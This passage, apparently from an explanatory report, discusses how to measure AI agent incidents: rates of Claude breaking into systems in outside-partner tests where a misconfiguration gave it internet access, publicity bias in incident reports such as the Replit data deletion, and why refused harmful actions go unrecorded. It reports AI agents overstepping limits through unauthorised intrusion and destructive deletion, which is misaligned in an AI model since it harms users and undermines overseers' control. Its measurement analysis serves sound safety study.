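The first rate is about 2,500 times the last. The last rate looks reassuring mainly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no internet access and couldn't have broken into anything. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner. In these tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The most useful rate would count only runs with that error. The first scan also missed one of the four incidents, so the number found depends on the search as well as on Claude's behaviour.

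Publicity also distorts the record of incidents. Yue's story spread partly because her job is making AI systems safe, and Lemkin already had an audience. Someone who loses holiday photos to an agent may never mention it. Many articles about one event also don't amount to independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists five reports under its entry for the Replit deletion, but much of the coverage quotes the same posts by Lemkin and Masad.

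Published incidents are an even worse guide to how often approval works, because harmful actions that reviewers refuse usually go unreported. Suppose people approved 40 harmful actions and the news covered all of them. Reviewers who catch 60% of harmful actions would approve 40 if agents proposed 100, and reviewers who catch 13.6% would approve 40 if agents proposed about 46. The news reports would look the same, although the first group would have prevented 60 harmful actions and the second only about six.

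The accounts company can avoid this problem in its own records by following up refusals as well as losses. If a clerk refuses the $4,800 payment and a call to the supplier shows that the invoice was forged, the company should record the forgery in its log. Over a year, those entries would give the company a minimum count of the harmful requests its reviewers had stopped.
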